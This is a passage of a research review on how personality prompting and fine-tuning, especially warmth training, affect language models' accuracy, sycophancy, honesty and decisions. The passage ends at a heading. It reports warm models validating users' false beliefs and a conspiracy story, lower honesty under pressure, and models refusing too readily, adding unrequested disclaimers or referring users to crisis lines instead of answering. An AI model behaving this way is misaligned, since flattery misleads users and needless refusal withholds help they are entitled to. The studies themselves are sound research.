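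The claim that LoRA gives the strongest personality is based mostly on agreeableness scores. LoRA raised agreeableness by 0.97 on Gemma and 0.95 on Llama, while prompting raised it by 0.50 and 0.32. For the other four traits, prompting did as well as LoRA or slightly better on average. No method raised openness by more than 0.24, probably because the models already scored high on it.

In Llama, LoRA looks consistently worse only on bias. The BBQ score rose for all five adapters, by 4.7 to 16.4, but for only three of the five prompts. Handa and colleagues trained no control adapter, so fine-tuning in general could be the cause.

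#### Steering

Steering had by far the largest losses, with MMLU accuracy down by 45 points for agreeableness and 43 for conscientiousness. It also changed the traits less than the other methods did. But the accuracy figures may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so a model would have to start at about 70% to lose 45 points and still match guessing. Gemma 2 2B normally scores well below 70%, so the steered model probably did worse than guessing, which usually means it failed to give an answer the scorer could use.

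The bias results are similar. The BBQ score fell by exactly 29.7 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. Two traits are unlikely to have identical effects, but the drops would match if the model had stopped giving usable answers in both cases and scored zero. Handa and colleagues say the text stayed coherent, so the model may have talked in character without choosing an option. Whatever the cause, steering at these strengths is unsuitable for work that needs a definite answer.

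Handa and colleagues also offer a "stability" score to help developers choose a method. Steering for conscientiousness ranks highest, even though it was one of the worst options in the study, lowering the MMLU score by 43 points and raising the BBQ score by 22.1.

#### The same model with different losses

Li et al. and Handa et al. both tested Llama 3 8B on MMLU but got very different results. In Li et al.'s tests, the original model scored 51.2%. It averaged about 27%, close to chance, with a one-line trait prompt, and about 41% after SFT. Handa et al. found average losses of 1 or 2 points. The two groups also disagree about which method does more harm. In Li et al.'s tests, prompting lowered scores more than SFT did in both sizes of model.

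The same model on the same test lost 24 points in one study and 2 in the other, a gap that is hard to attribute to personality. A likely reason is the way the two groups collected answers. Handa and colleagues had the model reason step by step and used GPT-4.1 Mini to find the final answer in its reply. Li and colleagues used standard testing software, which is more likely to miss an answer in an unexpected format. The groups also used different prompts and different sets of questions, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Expert roles may have caused a similar scoring problem for Hu, Rostami and Thomason, whose Llama model scored below chance on social science.

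### Personality picked up from reading

Training text can also change a model's questionnaire scores when nobody has chosen a trait. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) made eleven variants of the Llama 3 8B base model by training each one further to predict a different set of ordinary texts. The "legal analyst", for example, was trained on American court opinions, and the "technical communicator" on programming forums and code. Each variant then answered a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and took MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro.

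Wang and colleagues report that models do best when they are either very expressive or very restrained, and that restraint helps with complex reasoning. They also report that extraversion correlates with scores on MMLU-Pro, at 0.43 for science and mathematics and 0.48 for social science. These two findings seem to conflict, since extraversion is the opposite of restraint.

The correlations depend almost entirely on one model. The original Llama had the highest extraversion score of the twelve models and the highest scores in both subject groups. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.06 for science and mathematics and 0.11 for social science. The original did best in 11 of the 14 subject groups across the two tests, so the simplest explanation is that extra training made the model slightly worse, whatever text was used. The "health advisor" was trained on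 medical research and an encyclopedia, but its score on MMLU's health questions fell from 69.8% to 62.1%.

The personality scores are doubtful too. All the variants averaged between 2.75 and 3.5 on every trait, close to the midpoint of the scale. They were also trained only to predict text, and questionnaire answers from models of this kind failed the reliability checks run by Serapio-García and colleagues. The study therefore shows that the text a model is trained on changes its test scores, but not that a change in personality is the cause.

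### What small, older models can tell us

Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. The most capable model in these four studies is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, which Fitz and colleagues prompted but did not fine-tune. None of the studies measured how Big Five training affects the scores of a leading model from 2026.

Small models are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. Experiments on them show that a personality can stop a model from giving answers in the expected form, that adapters trained in the same way can reduce performance by very different amounts, and that a few adjectives can make a model much less cautious. Researchers can repeat these experiments cheaply and inspect the weights, which they can't do with most commercial models.

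The size of an effect, and sometimes even its direction, is much harder to predict from one model to another. On MMLU, Gemma 2 2B lost about 7 points on average with prompting or LoRA, while Llama 3 8B lost 1 or 2. Baines and colleagues likewise found that larger models lost less accuracy when several adapters were combined. But effects don't always shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues found that neuroticism had opposite effects in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and Fitz and colleagues found GPT-4.1 the most sensitive of their models to low conscientiousness, although it coped relatively well with other traits. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at playing a role. If so, a stronger model might keep its abilities and still give worse answers, because it plays a careless character more convincingly.

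Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, which could protect their scores if the reasoning stays out of character. Handa and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for step-by-step reasoning and found almost no loss, which fits this idea. But reasoning doesn't protect everything, since GPT-5.4 was among the eight models that followed explicit rules less often when Ji and colleagues added a role to the request.

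## Warmth training and factual accuracy

When Li and colleagues made Llama 3 70B more agreeable, its test scores rose or fell by about three points, depending on the method. Agreeableness is closely related to warmth, the degree to which responses convey good intent, friendliness and care. Many companies want their chatbots to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026) that training for warmth makes models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) that most of the damage comes from the training data and would occur without any added warmth.

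### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest by type of request (such as factual, creative, technical or advice) and drew equally from each type so that the models wouldn't become warm in only one kind of task. The final set had 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses.

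GPT-4o then rewrote every response in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, informal language and plenty of "we". It also had to validate the user's feelings while leaving every fact unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewritten responses with the originals to check that the facts were the same.

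The researchers used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by how much more probability GPT-2, a small older model, assigned to a response after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

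The test questions came from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, MedQA and a smaller set called Disinfo. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories and other false stories. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. Its marks agreed with those of two human raters 86% and 90% of the time.

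Warm models made more mistakes on all four question sets. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the set, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

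Some wrong answers support a false story in a friendly tone. When a user asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral Small invited the user to explore this "intriguing piece of history" together and said that declassified documents supported the escape. Other mistakes have no obvious link to pleasing the user. The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, then added that the United States played a significant role in it.

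### Sadness and false beliefs

People often tell chatbots how they feel, so Ibrahim and colleagues put a personal remark before each question. Remarks expressing sadness, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately," widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models to 11.9 percentage points. Remarks expressing admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points, and those expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference.

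The researchers also tested the models for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user who is wrong. They used questions in which the user suggests a false answer, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

Warm models make more mistakes even when the user suggests nothing, so sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the belief accounts for about 3.4 points. Suppose an original model gets 20% of questions wrong, and 26% when the user suggests a wrong answer. Its warm version might get 27.6% and 37% wrong. The suggestion raises the original model's error rate by 6 points and the warm model's by 9.4. Warmth has made the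 model more sycophantic, but most of its extra mistakes would have happened without the suggestion.

The preprint also lists results for each model. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
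| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Every number is positive, which is good evidence that the loss in accuracy is real, but the effect of a user's sadness varies widely between models. Sadness more than doubled the gap in Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B, and it accounted for nearly all of the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the gap on questions without a false belief was smaller when the user was sad, so the average of 11.9 doesn't describe a general weakness with sad users.

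#### The abstract's "10 to 30" points

Ibrahim and colleagues say in their abstract that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The average increase was only 7.43 points, so the range seems to describe the worse results. The preprint gives the increase for 90 combinations of five models, nine kinds of context, and the presence or absence of a false belief. The increases run from 0.2 to 27.5 points, and about a third are 10 or more. Most of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen, and none of the increases listed for GPT-4o is above 8.2. Each figure averages four question sets, so the increase on a single set could be higher.

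For an ordinary question with no personal remark and no false belief, 7 points is a better estimate than the 10-point minimum that the abstract might suggest. For the most capable of the five models, the figure was about 4 points.

### Checks on other explanations

Warmth training could have damaged the models in some general way. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Most scores barely changed. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o from 84.3% to 82.2%, and no model lost more than 3 points on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B is also the model with almost no loss on plain questions in the table above, so the MMLU losses don't predict which models become less accurate in conversation. (The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.)

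Warm responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter responses tended to contain more errors. But each additional 100 characters lowered the error rate by only 0.32 points, so the 143-character difference explains less than half a point of the increase in errors. After adjusting for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

#### Cold rewrites

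In the most informative check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations after GPT-4o had rewritten the responses in a cold tone that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Qwen and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama improved. Across all conditions, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

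This result also makes another explanation unlikely, namely that the models learned factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced when it made the responses warmer. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any mistakes would probably have carried over and the cold models would have learned them too.

The cold responses are still an imperfect control because they are more concise as well as less friendly, and Llama's improvement suggests that a terse style can raise the score on its own. The terse style could therefore have cancelled out a loss of accuracy from training on the conversations. Training on the original, unrewritten responses would have settled this, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't do that.

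#### Warmth by system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the original versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o a system prompt with nearly the same instructions GPT-4o had followed when rewriting. They describe the effects as similar to those of training but weaker and less consistent.

In the preprint, the warmth prompt affected two of the models differently. Qwen became less accurate in all 18 conditions, by 1.6 to 11.8 points. Llama became more accurate in 15 of the 18, including a gain of 4.4 points on plain questions. Its largest loss, 3.7 points, came when a sad user stated a false belief. The prompt results therefore support the claim that warmth generally reduces accuracy in Qwen, but in Llama they support, at most, a loss when a user is upset or already has the wrong answer.

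### Training on the original responses

Shi and colleagues ran the missing comparison and attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the tasks it does afterwards. The shared ChatGPT conversations used for training are long and varied, while the tests mostly consist of single factual or reasoning questions. A model that adapts to such conversations, whatever their tone, may get worse at answering the test questions.

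They rebuilt the dataset from the same public collection but made it about ten times larger, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on different versions of it. One version kept the original responses, and another had warm rewrites based on the instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

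| Test | Training responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | original | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA | warm | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | original | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| TriviaQA | warm | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| MedQA | original | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| MedQA | warm | −3 | −4 | −9 |
| GSM8K | original | −14 | +1 | −27 |
| GSM8K | warm | +2 | −3 | −23 |

Training on the original responses lowered every model's accuracy on the first three tests, and training on the warm rewrites did not consistently lower it further. Of the nine comparisons, the warm version scored lower in four, higher in four and the same in one. Without the original responses as a control, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of warmth.

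However, this design also has a weakness, because the original and warm responses may differ in quality as well as tone. The originals came from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, and a language model rewrote them to be warmer, which may also have tidied them up. If the rewrites were better written, that could hide a harmful effect of warmth.

The two studies overlap least on sycophancy. Shi and colleagues used questions about philosophy, politics and language research in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses an answer from a list. Before any training, the three models picked an answer other than the user's only 4 to 6% of the time, so warmth training could hardly have lowered that rate. Most of these questions also have no correct answer, so the test doesn't show whether a model will tell a user that a stated fact is false. It therefore can't refute Ibrahim and colleagues'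 finding about false beliefs.

### Warm prompts and a reward for empathy

A warm system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it should do no harm if distribution shift were the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the most neutral one with the warm prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, minimal | GPT-4o mini, warm | Llama 3.1 8B, minimal | Llama 3.1 8B, warm |
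|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 82.0% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| MedQA | 75.6% | 73.2% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.2% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 64.6% |

Shi and colleagues correctly conclude that the effect depends on the model and the task, but their results are also some of the best evidence for the opposing view. Llama lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA with no change in its training. GPT-4o mini got worse on all four tests.

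Two of the larger changes probably reflect the format of the answers. On TriviaQA, an answer earns credit only if it matches the key, so a chatty paraphrase can be marked wrong even when it is right. Llama's 26-point gain on GSM8K may have come from the warm prompt encouraging the model to show its working. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B without warmth training scored 77.1% on the same test after writing out its reasoning. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, reprint a word problem with an instruction to return only a number, and their minimal prompt includes an instruction to give direct, concise answers. The minimal prompt also includes a ban on emotional language, so the warm prompt is compared with a rather cold one instead of a normal one.

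Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 3,000 emotional messages, the model wrote eight replies. A judge model scored how well each one understood the user's feelings, expressed care and met the user's unspoken need. Training then made the higher-scoring replies more likely. The reward also included terms for length and general quality, but nothing checked the replies against an answer key.

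After training, the model's score for empathy on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K didn't change and MedQA rose by 2 points. This is a mild version of the trade-off Ibrahim and colleagues describe. But it comes from a single run, with no comparison model trained with a reward unrelated to empathy, so the cause could again be the data.

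### Matching tone to the task

Shi and colleagues argue that a model should be warm only when the situation calls for it. To test this, they built a training set of 4,803 examples that resemble the tests, many of them from the tests' own training questions. GPT-4o wrote the responses in one of four tones:

- direct for mathematics, logic and law (40% of the examples)
- professional for medicine and safety (29%)
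- warm for mental health (17%)
- firm for users who are wrong or want agreement (15%)

A second version had the same questions, but all the responses were warm.

Both versions did much less damage than the ChatGPT conversations. When all the responses were warm, Llama lost 1 point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and tests. They may be right, but the training set was also less than a third as large, which limits the possible damage. Practice on questions from the same source could also have offset some losses.

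The two versions differed most clearly on MASK, a test of honesty. The test uses direct questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to contradict that belief, for example with a request for an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax. The table shows how often the models stayed honest.

| Model | Before training | All warm | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
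| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Warm training lowered honesty scores on MASK in all three models, even with data designed to avoid distribution shift. MASK has only 125 items, so chance could explain Qwen's 9-point drop, but it is unlikely to explain Llama's 23-point drop. Training with matched tones led to higher honesty scores than warm training in all three models. Both kinds of training used the same questions and settings, so the difference must come from the responses.

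The difference in honesty may not come from warmth alone. The matched version contained firm responses that correct the user, which teach honesty directly. No version had a neutral tone throughout, so nobody knows how much honesty a neutral model would have lost. In the larger experiment, which used the original responses as a control, the warm models scored 2 to 15 points higher on MASK than the control models. With GPT-4o mini, the warm prompt raised honesty from 12% to 44%. MASK also penalises a model for writing the article the user asked for, which is not quite the same as misinforming someone who wants to know the truth.

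When Shi and colleagues applied tone matching to the ChatGPT conversations, all three models became less empathetic on counselling questions than they were before training. Tone matching also barely reduced sycophancy. Llama, which improved most, still chose the user's opinion about 90% of the time.

#### Emotional remarks around factual questions

Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness made warm models worse in three of five cases. Shi and colleagues tested for a similar effect with EMOFACT, a set of 1,664 test questions. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to each question, once before it and once after it, for a total of 13,312 variants.

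The six models tested were the untrained Llama and DeepSeek models and the versions trained on the 4,803 examples. Emotional remarks lowered accuracy on medical reasoning in five of the six. The untrained Llama had the largest drop, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis line instead of answering. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the effects were mostly small and not consistently worse for the warm models than for the untrained ones. Honesty scores on MASK rose in all six models.

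So EMOFACT doesn't reproduce the finding that warm models do especially badly with upset users. However, some of its emotional remarks are strange. One word problem about typing speed ends with the user "drowning in despair". A model may well treat that as a warning sign, whereas "I'm feeling down about everything lately" is closer to what people say in passing. EMOFACT also doesn't combine emotion with a false belief, the condition in which Ibrahim and colleagues found some of the largest gaps.

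### Weighing the two explanations

Distribution shift is a poor explanation for the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, because their cold models learned from the same conversations and stayed accurate. The shift could still have reduced accuracy if the cold models' terse style offset the loss, but it seems unlikely that the two effects would cancel almost exactly in both Qwen and GPT-4o.

The training itself is a much better explanation for the losses that Shi and colleagues found than for those that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because Shi and colleagues trained their models harder. Ibrahim and colleagues showed each model 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues showed theirs 15,870 once, about five times as many counting repeats. Shi and colleagues also used adapters of twice the rank and twice the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. All three of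 their models had 8 billion parameters, the size at which Ibrahim and colleagues saw their only large drop on MMLU. Heavy training of small models could easily cause losses big enough to hide an effect of tone.

The test format also matters. Most of the tests Shi and colleagues used require the model to choose from a list or match an answer exactly, which leaves little room to soften an answer or go along with a user. Ibrahim and colleagues used free-text answers, where a model can do both.

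Warmth training like that of Ibrahim and colleagues probably lowers accuracy by several points more than fine-tuning alone does. A warm prompt alone lowered several of the scores that Shi and colleagues measured, so their evidence does not fully support their claim that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is". But they are right that such studies need a neutral control, and that a developer who fine-tunes a small model on old chat logs should expect accuracy to drop whatever the tone.

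One experiment could decide the matter. It would train the same models on four versions of the same conversations: the original responses, a neutral rewrite, a warm rewrite and a cold rewrite. One model would write all three rewrites, at equal length. The neutral rewrite is the important addition, because it separates the effect of warmth from the effect of rewriting. The two explanations predict different results:

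| Training responses | If warmth is the cause | If the data are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | little change | more errors |
| Neutral rewrite | little change | more errors |
| Warm rewrite | more errors | about as many errors as the neutral rewrite |
| Cold rewrite | little change | about as many errors as the neutral rewrite |

The researchers would need to run it with both lighter and heavier training, on small and large models, and with free-text questions that include false beliefs. Quite possibly, both explanations are partly right, with warmth adding errors under light training and the data having the larger effect under heavy training.

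### Possible causes of the trade-off

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways in which warmth and error might have become linked. First, people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, so warm language and inaccurate statements may often occur together in the text that models learn from. A model that learns to use more warm language would then also make more inaccurate statements. Second, if human raters tend to prefer a kind answer to a correct one, models trained on their preferences learn to choose kindness when the two conflict.

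No one has tested either idea directly. In three models, the gap was larger for sad users, which fits both ideas because people would be most tempted to tell those users a white lie. The odd mistake about World War II doesn't fit either idea very well.

A simpler possibility is that the model learned more than warmth from the training data. GPT-4o rewrote the training responses under instructions to validate feelings and offer reassurance in every one, even in answers to technical questions. A model trained on these responses may learn to validate beliefs as well as feelings. If so, the problem is indiscriminate validation, and a model could be friendly without it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. Adding a model trained this way to the experiment above would show whether a warm tone itself harms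 accuracy.

Another proposed cause is that models misjudge what the user wants. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, cite research suggesting that models underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. They studied a related failure, in which a warm reply contains nothing false but leaves out the help the user needs. For example, someone who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A poor reply offers sympathy and suggests talking to friends, without mentioning unemployment benefits or health insurance. To detect this, raters ignore the supportive sentences and check whether the rest answers the question.

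An accuracy test would miss such a reply, and so would a sycophancy test, because the user hasn't said anything wrong. The failure also seems to be avoidable. After SFT, the open model OLMo 2 failed this way in 52.3% of the cases where a distressed user faced a hard practical limit, such as a deadline. After DPO, the rate was 13.8%. This makes it less likely that preference training always favours comfort over substance. The result presumably depends on which responses the preference data reward.

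The most recent evidence on sycophancy also suggests that a model can be warm without agreeing with the user. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, compared system prompts on four current models. One prompt told the model to hold its position under pressure, draw only proportionate conclusions and be as warm as the situation called for. With this prompt, the sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 55.1% to 28.2% in GLM 5.3, from 42.3% to 18.7% in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra. The models did not become cold, since they failed to give appropriate validation in at most 2 of 110 samples.

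A second prompt had the same rules about holding a position but a neutral tone. It lowered sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, so warmth may increase sycophancy even when a model has clear instructions not to give way. But with the neutral tone, 8% to 42% of replies, depending on the model, failed to give the validation that the situation called for.

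## Decisions compared with self-description and tone

Training models to be warm changed how often they were right as well as how they sounded, so a personality can affect more than tone. It is less clear whether a model's decisions match the personality it is given. A model told to be cautious might describe itself as cautious and write carefully but still take the same gambles as before.

### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

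Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five questionnaire, another on self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals), and four tasks adapted from psychology:

- a game with 32 face-down cards, in which good cards earn points but a bad card costs points and ends the game, and the model decides how many to turn over
- a word-sorting test of social bias, in which the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to "Black" or "White"
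- factual questions for which the model rates its confidence twice
- moral dilemmas that the model answers twice, the second time after the user has taken the opposite view

Research on people predicts how traits should relate to behaviour in these tasks. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

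Han and colleagues changed only the sampling temperature and a bland system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so each model's personality barely varied. This made it hard to detect whether traits predicted anything.

Their experiment with trait prompts avoids this problem. They told models to be, for example, "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", then tested whether they could tell from a model's scores if it had received the prompt. When self-rated agreeableness rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the model had the prompt rose about fiftyfold. The same rise in sycophancy on the moral dilemmas raised the odds by only 3%, which was not significant. A prompt for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not the number of cards.

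The tasks may explain part of this result. A compassionate character has no obvious reason to drop its moral judgement when someone disagrees, and a disciplined one may work out the same number of cards as any other character. Stronger prompts can also change behaviour, as when Fitz and colleagues made models "extremely" careless and the models abandoned their answers under challenge far more often. Trait prompts can therefore affect what a model does, but a questionnaire is a poor way to detect the effect.

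### Better questions and better tasks

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the task itself, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average for risk, honesty and sycophancy, which is similar to the correlation between such answers and behaviour in people. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07.

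In the bias test, however, models whose answers expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias tended to sort them in a more stereotyped way (a correlation of −0.59).

A model's behaviour may match its self-reports only because it can see its earlier answers. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation. The link between self-reports and behaviour remained for bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. They conclude that some self-reports and behaviours have a common cause in the model, while others match only because the earlier answers are still in the context. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

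Models' self-descriptions can be a poor guide to their behavior even when the questionnaire is designed for them rather than for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers were reliable, but they barely matched how 151 people rated the models' responses, with an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40.

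For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 11 decision tasks, keeping only tasks in which people's choices matched their questionnaire answers. They measured the gap between self-description and decisions as the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the five traits. The gap was 0.445 for people, a typical difference of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. For three Qwen3 models, it rose with size, from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 0.849 at 32 billion and 1.541 at 235 billion, the last being a typical difference of about 1.2 points. The largest was also a reasoning model, so size may not be the cause.

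A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model with no marked personality can also have one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap of the four, at 0.189, because nearly all its scores were close to the midpoint.

Yang and colleagues also found that most models expressed assigned personas more reliably in self-reports than in decisions. The gap shrank in 12 of 13 models when they had to say, before deciding, what their traits were, which ones the situation involved, and how to act consistently with them. So at least part of the gap seems to arise because models don't apply a persona to a decision unless prompted to.

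### SPACE: Thinking and Feeling variants

None of these studies trained a personality into the model's weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *More Than Just Style*, which uses a benchmark called SPACE to compare how training and prompting affect decisions. They used the Myers-Briggs distinction between Thinking, which emphasises logic and consistency, and Feeling, which emphasises personal values and concern for others.

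They started with four models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training data consisted of 12,159 pairs of responses, one in a Thinking style and one in a Feeling style. They used DPO to train a Thinking variant of each model to prefer the Thinking response, then swapped the preferred and rejected responses to train a Feeling variant. Both variants learned from the same text, so they are good controls for each other.

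For comparison, the original models received a prompt that names the Myers-Briggs preference. In the Feeling version, this is followed by "Make decisions using empathy and personal values" and an instruction to do so silently.

#### Questionnaire answers

The prompts changed the models' answers to a questionnaire with 46 Thinking-or-Feeling questions much more than training did. The original Qwen2.5 7B gave the Feeling answer to 22 questions. This rose to 26 with Feeling training and 44 with the Feeling prompt, and fell to 19 with Thinking training and 1 with the Thinking prompt. The original Llama 3.2 3B gave the Feeling answer to 29 questions. This rose to 38 with Feeling training and 43 with the Feeling prompt, and fell to 18 with Thinking training and 4 with the Thinking prompt.

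This is unsurprising, because the prompt names the preference that the questionnaire measures. The training was also fairly gentle, since Liu and colleagues set β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, to 1.0, ten times the value used in Open Character Training.

#### Capability checks

A model that had become worse at reading or reasoning would also make different choices, so Liu and colleagues tested the variants on ARC-Easy (school science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and GSM8K. Of 24 scores, 22 were within 1.2 percentage points of the original model's. The largest change was a drop of 2.25 points on BoolQ for the Thinking variant of Llama 3.2 3B. Prompts did more harm on ARC-Easy, lowering all six scores by 0.85 to 5.65 points.

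The mathematics results are less convincing. Both Qwen models scored below 17% on GSM8K, compared with 79% for Llama 3.2 3B, although they beat it on the other two tests. This suggests a problem with the scoring or the format of the answers. The scoring for Llama was also lenient, since a reply counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. In another evaluation, which accepted only the last number in a reply, the Thinking variant scored 35.0% and the Feeling variant 13.1%. The two variants may differ in mathematical ability or only in how they end their replies. The claim that capability stayed "broadly stable" is therefore well supported for science and reading but not for mathematics.

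#### Choices

The decision tasks include bargaining, stock trades, travel plans and choices between gambles. One task uses 119 conversations about films from the INSPIRED dataset. After a recommendation, the model can accept it, reject it or ask for more information. In another task, the model chooses between two machines that pay rewards, after being shown one result from machine A and three from machine B. The table shows how often each model asked for more information and how often it chose the less-tested machine.

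| Model | Asked for more: original | Thinking | Feeling | Less-tested machine: original | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 5.9% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 20.2% | 84.0% | 20.9% | 37.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 81.5% | 91.6% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 30.6% |

In every model, the Feeling variant asked for more information more often and chose the less-tested machine less often than the Thinking variant, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Feeling variant asked for more information in 89 of the 119 conversations and the Thinking variant in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, the variants differed by 4 conversations, which is not statistically significant.

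Some of these differences affect task performance. The Circa dataset tests whether a model understands indirect answers, such as "I have an early start tomorrow" in reply to an invitation. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B labelled 72.4% of these answers unclear, compared with 23.9% for the original model and 2.7% for the Thinking variant. Accuracy was 23.6% for the Feeling variant, 58.5% for the original and 70.5% for the Thinking variant. In simulated bargaining, the Feeling variant of Qwen2.5 3B walked away from 48.2% of negotiations and the Thinking variant from 0.3%. In the other three models, neither variant walked away from more than 1.3%.

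#### Training compared with prompting

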